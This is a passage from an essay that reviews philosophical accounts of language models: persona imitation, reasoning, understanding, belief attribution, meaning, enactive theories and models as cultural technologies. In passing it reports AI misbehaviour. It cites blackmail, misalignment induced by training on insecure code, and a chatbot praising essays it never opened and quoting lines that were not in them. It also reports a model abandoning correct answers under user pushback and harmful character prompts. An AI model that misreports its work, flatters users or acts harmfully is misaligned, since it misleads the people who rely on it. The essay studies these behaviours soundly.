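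Distance from the assistant was moderately related to harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The choice of character mattered too, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant but "demon" led to more harmful answers. To test whether the position itself makes a difference, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for it:

new activations = old activations + v × max(minimum − position, 0)

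Here v is the assistant direction, scaled to length 1. If the minimum is 5, the formula adds 2 units of v when the position is 3 and nothing when it is 6. Applying the formula reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a harmful character by nearly 60%, without lowering the model's scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and following instructions.

### Arguing, admitting mistakes and declining

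The speaker account gives a natural explanation of why a model does these things at all. On this account, a model answers an objection with a revised definition because it is playing a thoughtful philosopher, who would do the same. It admits mistakes because a conscientious person would, and it refuses to help someone break into a former partner's email because a decent person would refuse.

This account is particularly good at explaining refusals. It makes sense of Anthropic's finding that training a model on ethical advice also reduced blackmail, because someone who gives careful ethical advice is unlikely to be a blackmailer. The inference is the same as in the brake example, except that here the evidence is good behaviour.

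These accounts explain self-correction less well. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, but began its answer by calling it incorrect, then corrected itself and apologised. The apology is in character, but few people would make that mistake after checking the sum. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was combining two conflicting ideas of the assistant, one who says "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and one who is knowledgeable. This is possible, but nobody would have predicted the answer from the assistant's character.

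The imitation view also doesn't settle whether the philosopher's counterexample is valid or the correction is right, and it doesn't explain how the model recognised that the account belonged to someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 produced counterexamples in the style of a philosopher every time, but philosophers accepted only about a third of those they judged. Its character explains why it offered counterexamples, but not why some of them worked.

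### Imitating competence requires competence

A novelist can make a character a brilliant chess player by writing that she won in twenty moves. But if the novel prints the moves and readers play through them, the novelist has to find good moves or copy them from a real game. A language model playing a mathematician is in the same position when somebody checks the proof. Predicting that a great mathematician would write the correct next line isn't enough to produce that line. If the proof is new, the model can't copy the line and has to find it, which is a large part of doing mathematics.

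Saying that the model imitates a competent reasoner explains why it tries to give a correct proof and not a comic one, but doesn't explain how it can find a correct proof for a new problem. Marks and colleagues make a similar distinction about mistakes. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known any better. Marks and colleagues attribute many of the stranger mistakes that assistants make, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", to the model's own limits.

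A defender can reply that the model acquired its competence by learning to predict competent people. This is probably true of much of its competence, but an ability learned by imitation is still real, as when a child learns long division from a teacher. The reply is less convincing for abilities that come from reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games to imitate. They also cite evidence that small language models can pick up new chess skills during later training, although in other experiments models struggled to learn unfamiliar codes.

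Another reply is that a model may have abilities that the character it is playing lacks. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a simulator has at least the combined abilities of all the characters it can produce. A model that can play chess like a master still has that ability when it plays the part of a beginner. Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, gives the example of a list in which each product of two primes comes before the primes themselves. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts it from left to right has to factor each product, which is much harder for large numbers.

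This reply is sound, but it could excuse any failure. Researchers can test it by giving the model the same problem and changing only the character it plays. If the model solves the problem as an expert but not as a beginner, playing the beginner caused the failure. If it fails as every character they try, it probably lacks the ability.

Existing results show that character and ability can vary separately. When Costa and Vicente trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, its score for good behaviour fell from 93 to 42, but they detected no loss of accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions without making more factual errors. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase its factual errors, but GPT-4o hadn't lost its knowledge, since the researchers had changed only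 its activations while it wrote.

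## Accounts based on reasoning, belief or cultural transmission

The character a model plays can explain why it tries to give a correct proof, but not how it finds one. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that models reason or understand. Others ask what it would take for a model to have beliefs, whether its words mean anything, or how it passes on human culture. These accounts address different questions, so several could be true of the same model.

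### Simulated reasoning

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) accept that "stochastic parrot" was a fair description of early language models, but think it no longer fits models that reason in writing before they answer. A model that writes down a partial result can use it in the next step, find that it conflicts with an earlier one, and try another approach. Kempt and Lavie conclude that such models gain information from their own output, whereas a parrot gains nothing from hearing itself talk. They call the process simulated reasoning because the models learned it by imitating people who think aloud, and they argue that the simulation is itself a form of reasoning.

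They define reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity. A system could have this ability without understanding the concepts involved. Many people can divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, but couldn't say why this works.

Kempt and Lavie discuss an objection from Felin and Holweg, who argue that people reason from theories about what causes what, while a model only computes outputs from data. Somebody who knows why roosters crow at dawn won't try to delay the sunrise by silencing one. A system without such a theory could easily confuse two situations that people describe in similar words. Kempt and Lavie concede that models lack common sense and that their reasoning is brittle, but reply that most people don't build theories like Newton either, and get by on experience and practical know-how. This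 is a good reason not to set the standard for reasoning too high, but it doesn't show that models can reason about causes.

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) defends the opposite view. Højer takes reasoning to mean thinking about something logically and systematically, and points out that next-token training doesn't force a model to obey logic. Højer argues that when a model's output is logically consistent, this is only because its training data contained regularities that approximate logic.

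Højer proposes two ways to measure how close the approximation is. Suppose the prompt is "If it rains, the match is off. It is raining. Is the match on?" and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.95 and "Yes" 0.05. When the first sentence becomes "The match is off whenever it rains", it gives "No" 0.80 and "Yes" 0.20. The first measure is

effect of rewording = ½ × sum over tokens of |p(token | first wording) − p(token | second wording)|

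which is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. The second is how far the probability of the correct conclusion falls short of 1, which is 0.05 for the first wording and 0.20 for the second. A system that always followed the rule would score 0 on both. The first measure needs some care, because a chattier wording might change "No" to "Nope" without affecting the logic.

The measures are more useful than the argument behind them. Højer relies on the fact that a language model is technically a Markov process. A theorem-proving program on an ordinary computer is also a Markov process, because its next step depends only on what is in its finite memory, yet it follows the rules of logic perfectly. Being a Markov process therefore can't rule out reasoning. Højer's description of training is also a poor fit for reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

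The two papers agree that a transformer can solve a larger class of problems if it writes out intermediate steps, and both cite a proof of this by Merrill and Sabharwal. They differ over what it means. Højer points out that if a program always picks the most probable token, the prompt already determines everything the model will write. In that sense the model learns nothing from its own output. But the numbers in a long division also determine the answer before anyone starts, and people still need to write down the remainders. Writing them down gives people partial results they can use, and a model can benefit from its intermediate steps in the same way.

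A 2024 experiment by Pfau and colleagues, which Kempt and Lavie themselves mention, is a more serious problem for their view. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens worked as well as written reasoning, and the model failed when it had neither. Højer cites a similar finding that logically invalid reasoning can still improve performance. In such cases the model benefits from having more tokens to compute with, whatever their content. If filler worked as well as written reasoning on most hard problems, the claim that models gain information from what they write would be false.

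Højer's view is harder to test, because Højer writes that even good scores on the two measures would show only that the model's probabilities are stable. But if a model reached the right conclusions in arguments whose logic conflicted with the usual patterns in its training data, and kept doing so however researchers reworded the premises, it would be hard to maintain that its consistency was just a by-product of those patterns.

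### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding consists in seeing connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects, rather than asking whether models understand in general.

In conceptual understanding, a model connects different appearances of the same thing. One example is a feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, the colon in ":)", and lines of code that draw eyes. In understanding the state of the world, a model connects such concepts into facts, as when it links a bridge to its city or tracks the board during a game. In principled understanding, a model connects many facts through one rule, as when a network adds numbers in a way that resembles turning the hands of a clock.

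Their best argument is that researchers have found examples of all three inside networks, and in several cases have changed a model's answers by changing the relevant internal state. They consider the objection that an expert could also find jet streams in the numbers of a climate model, though nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. They reply that Othello-GPT stores its board in a simple, orderly format and uses it to choose moves. This answers the worry that the board is only the researcher's interpretation, but not the demand that it be connected to real discs.

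Beckmann and Queloz also argue that a model handles most tasks with many mechanisms at once, some of which work much better than others. When Claude 3.5 is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway favours sports in general and another links Jordan to basketball. They compare the result to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and rarely consult each other.

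A model can contain the right procedure and still give the wrong answer. Researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the form of a syllogism, an argument such as "All apples are edible fruits, all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits". But models were less likely to accept a similar argument with absurd premises, in which all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are "institutions", because mechanisms that respond to whether the content is plausible outweighed the circuit. People make the same kind of mistake, so it doesn't distinguish models from people.

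An account with this many mechanisms could explain almost any result after the fact, so it needs independent evidence that the mechanisms are distinct. Merullo and colleagues provided some in 2025 by identifying and removing parameters that matter for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting memorised text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a supplied passage. If its logical reasoning had declined as much as its recitation, that would have been good evidence that the model's apparent reasoning was another form of recall.

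Beckmann and Queloz were more doubtful that models could discover a new principle while working on a problem, and cited the models' difficulties with ARC puzzles. That doubt looks much weaker now that a model has solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-2. Their concern about trust remains, because even a high score doesn't show which mechanisms produced it.

### Beliefs that predict behaviour

People say that a chess program wants to protect its queen because this helps them predict its next move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. We treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires, and expect it to do what would be rational given them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) applies the idea to language models, saying that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps us predict what the system does. A stricter theory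 requires an internal structure that represents the belief, such as a sentence in a language of thought. On Dennett's approach, such a structure might be enough for belief, but it isn't necessary.

Suppose a model says that a museum is closed on Mondays. If it believes this, it should also plan a visitor's trip for another day, correct an invitation to lunch at the museum café on Monday, and leave Monday blank on a poster of opening hours. A simpler hypothesis is that it has only learned to write "closed on Mondays" when someone asks about opening times. Both hypotheses predict the direct answer, but only the first predicts the other three behaviours. The belief is worth attributing to the model if it consistently predicts behaviour on tasks like these better than the simpler hypothesis does.

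Attributing beliefs to a model is less useful when its answers are inconsistent, and how much less depends on the pattern of inconsistency. GPT-5.1 seldom abandoned correct answers when users challenged them, so saying that it believed an answer was a good way to predict what it would say next. The same attribution predicted Claude 4.5's answers poorly when users challenged them, because it often abandoned correct ones.

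One could instead say that Claude held its belief weakly and thought the user might know better. This is reasonable, but it also predicts that expertise should be persuasive, and the evidence for that is mixed. Models gave more weight to sources with a better record, but bare claims of expertise were the least effective challenge. Attributing beliefs to a model doesn't help predict its behaviour if every conversation needs a new exception.

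It is also sometimes unclear which beliefs to attribute to a model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that models often take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a prompt describes a bank where everyone expects interest rates to rise, and the model then predicts a rise, it may have come to believe the forecast, or it may only be playing an employee. Asking the same question outside the story would help distinguish the two. If the model no longer predicts a rise, the forecast was part of the role.

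*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) objects that the stance is a harmless shortcut for thermostats but causes confusion when applied to language models, whose output is sophisticated enough for people to start believing in the model's empathy. The danger is real, but the stance doesn't justify that belief. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that adopting the stance implies nothing about what the system is really like, and that calling a model's behaviour intentional isn't evidence that it has intentions.

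The stance can even give reason to doubt that a model has empathy. Someone who cared about a user's sick father would ask about him the next day, but a model without saved notes has no record of him. However, the stance doesn't separate belief from very good imitation, since a system that imitated a believer perfectly across every question and situation would count as having the belief. Critics of models can fairly say that this makes belief too easy to have. The approach would fail in practice if a model's answers to logically related questions were no more consistent than one would expect from their wording.

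### Whether the words mean anything

Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, argues that using language is the only test of knowing it. Some linguists deny that models have learned language because the models can't draw a sentence's structure according to a particular theory of grammar. Lupyan replies that a five-year-old can't do this either. He compares the critics to people who see bears make fires and keep them going all winter, but insist the fire can't be real because bears aren't that kind of animal.

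Lupyan also says it is insulting to suppose that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users can't tell competent language from parroting. This argument is weaker, because in the 1960s users of ELIZA, a simple program that turned their statements into questions, also felt that they were talking to a sympathetic listener. Lupyan's informal tests of nonsense are more interesting evidence. People rated GPT-5's attempts at grammatical but meaningless sentences as about as meaningless as other people's. Base models could write that a cat barks at a dog but struggled to write real nonsense, which seldom occurs in ordinary text. Further training on a small dataset seemed to bring out the ability, although the dataset contained no judgements about grammar.

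Lupyan argues that using language includes working out what people think from what they say, communicating goals so that people can collaborate, and persuading them to act in one's interests. His view would be hard to defend if models that passed for human in short chats regularly failed at the first two when they worked with people. Failure at the third would not count against his view in the same way, because persuading people to act in one's interests assumes that the speaker has interests.

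Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set a much lower bar. They consider three statements that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Bender and colleagues reject the first statement. Cappelen and Dever (2025) accept it, but conclude that philosophers must completely rethink a theory of language built around human speakers. Stone and Stojnić reject the second statement instead and think an ordinary theory of human language already covers chatbots.

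Stone and Stojnić start from a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to show a literary agent. It praised essays it hadn't opened and quoted lines that weren't in them. We can call these statements false only if we assume they have their ordinary meaning. A critic could say that readers just tend to interpret the output as false statements, but Stone and Stojnić think that talking this way would soon make all meaning, including the meaning of what people say, a matter of what readers imagine.

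They support this with the example of a doctor who accidentally texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for the doctor's child. If the nurse then carries out a test at 4pm, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the instructions. The message had a meaning that the doctor never intended to convey to the nurse.

This is a good argument that what words mean can differ from what their writer intended, but the doctor still meant to write English words to somebody. Philosophers such as David Kaplan hold that a person must intend to repeat a particular word to count as using it at all. The doctor had that intention, but a chatbot may not. Stone and Stojnić therefore also rely on social conventions and the mechanical side of human speech. They point out that ChatGPT's replies answered questions, and qualified or withdrew earlier statements in ways that fit what those statements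 meant. If readers could find no such connections, or couldn't agree on what would make a reply true, it would be much harder to say that the text had a meaning of its own.

Their conclusion has little bearing on the dispute about mimicry, because a model may still produce a sentence "without reference to meaning" even if the sentence has a meaning. For example, an automatic sign in a railway station can display a true sentence about a late train, although nobody thinks the sign understands trains.

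Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, looks for a position between mere output and full speech. A model that withdraws a claim after a user gives a counterexample responds to the norms of conversation. A person who makes a claim is also responsible for it, because others can hold that person to it. Leighton thinks models respond to the norms but don't bear this responsibility, so they can take part in language without being full speakers. A model that never withdrew a claim after a counterexample, or withdrew claims at random, wouldn't qualify even for this weaker role.

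### Language as something living beings do

Enactive theories hold that language can't be separated from the people who use it. They treat the mind as something living beings do when they deal with their surroundings and each other. Birhane and McGann (2024) argue in *Large Models of What?* that engineers assume a language is a complete thing and that data can capture it. In their view, language is an activity that requires a body, participation with others and precariousness, which means that the speaker has something to lose. They think the simplest kind of language is more like playing with a baby who can't talk yet than like producing a grammatical sentence.

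Their best argument is that much of conversation never gets into text. When two people misunderstand each other, they can point, hesitate, look puzzled or inspect the thing they are discussing. Their main example of language with high stakes is algospeak, the coded wording people use on platforms that might suppress what they write. A model can learn these codes, but it doesn't lose an audience or income if a filter catches them.

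The argument is weaker where it predicts what models will do. Birhane and McGann compare a chatbot to a video game that generates new landscape wherever the player goes but shows only a blur when the player looks closely. They write that models can't update a discussion with shared reference points, and illustrate this with a conversation from April 2023 in which ChatGPT lost track of what was being discussed. The StateTrack-Bench results suggest that newer models do much better. If a model without a body could agree on new terms with a user, apply them for weeks and repair misunderstandings about them, that would refute the claim that such calibration needs shared bodily experience.

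That evidence wouldn't refute the definition of language as something only living beings do. A person who accepts the definition can agree that a model edits a contract perfectly and still say that only a lawyer doing the same work would be using language. The position is coherent, but it doesn't help predict whether the contract will contain a mistake.

### Models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned, and to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise information. The price of copper summarises a great deal about its production, so a builder can decide whether to buy some without knowing anything about mining. A large model likewise compresses a vast body of text, loses many of the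 details, and lets people work with the result. Gopnik and her colleagues think that comparing a model to a person, whether a speaker or a reasoner, is the wrong place to start.

The strongest argument for this view is that models depend heavily on people, including the people who wrote the training text, the workers who rate replies and the users who write prompts. The view also predicts that models will be more accurate in common situations than in rare or new ones. As predicted, GPT-4 correctly decoded likely sentences far more often than unlikely ones.

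Farrell and colleagues say that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers and the people who rated the model's replies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which Farrell wrote with the statistician Cosma Shalizi, calls it an illusion that the user is interacting only with the machine. It adds that researchers with access to the model and its training text can trace output to particular sources.

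This explains much about the letter, such as its polite opening and its claim that the applicant is excited about the role. But suppose two of the applicant's jobs have overlapping dates, and the model responds with a question about which date is wrong. The earlier applicants may have supplied the habit of checking, but they didn't know these dates. The model still had to compare the two jobs, and the account doesn't describe how it did that. Tracing the question back to training data doesn't fill this gap. If the question depends slightly on millions of documents, the user is about as closely connected to the people who wrote them as any English speaker is to everyone who ever shaped English.

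A stricter version of the view holds that models pass on knowledge but are poor at discovering it. Farrell's essay *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025) traces this version to Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, who argue that children learn by exploring the world and finding out what causes what, while models have only the text that people produced. Farrell and colleagues accepted that an artificial system could in principle learn as people do, but thought existing systems were far from doing so.

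The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are a problem for the stricter version, since no library contained a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture for a model to pass on. A defender can reply that mathematicians don't need contact with the physical world, and that a technology can produce something new by combining what people already know, as a market does when it arrives at a price that no buyer or seller knew. This reply preserves the comparison between models and markets but weakens the one with libraries. It also means that a model could both reason and be a cultural technology.

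The claim about causes is more secure, because proving a theorem doesn't require an experiment. Evidence against it would be a model that chose its own experiments on unfamiliar material, revised its conclusions based on the results, and regularly found causes nobody had written about.
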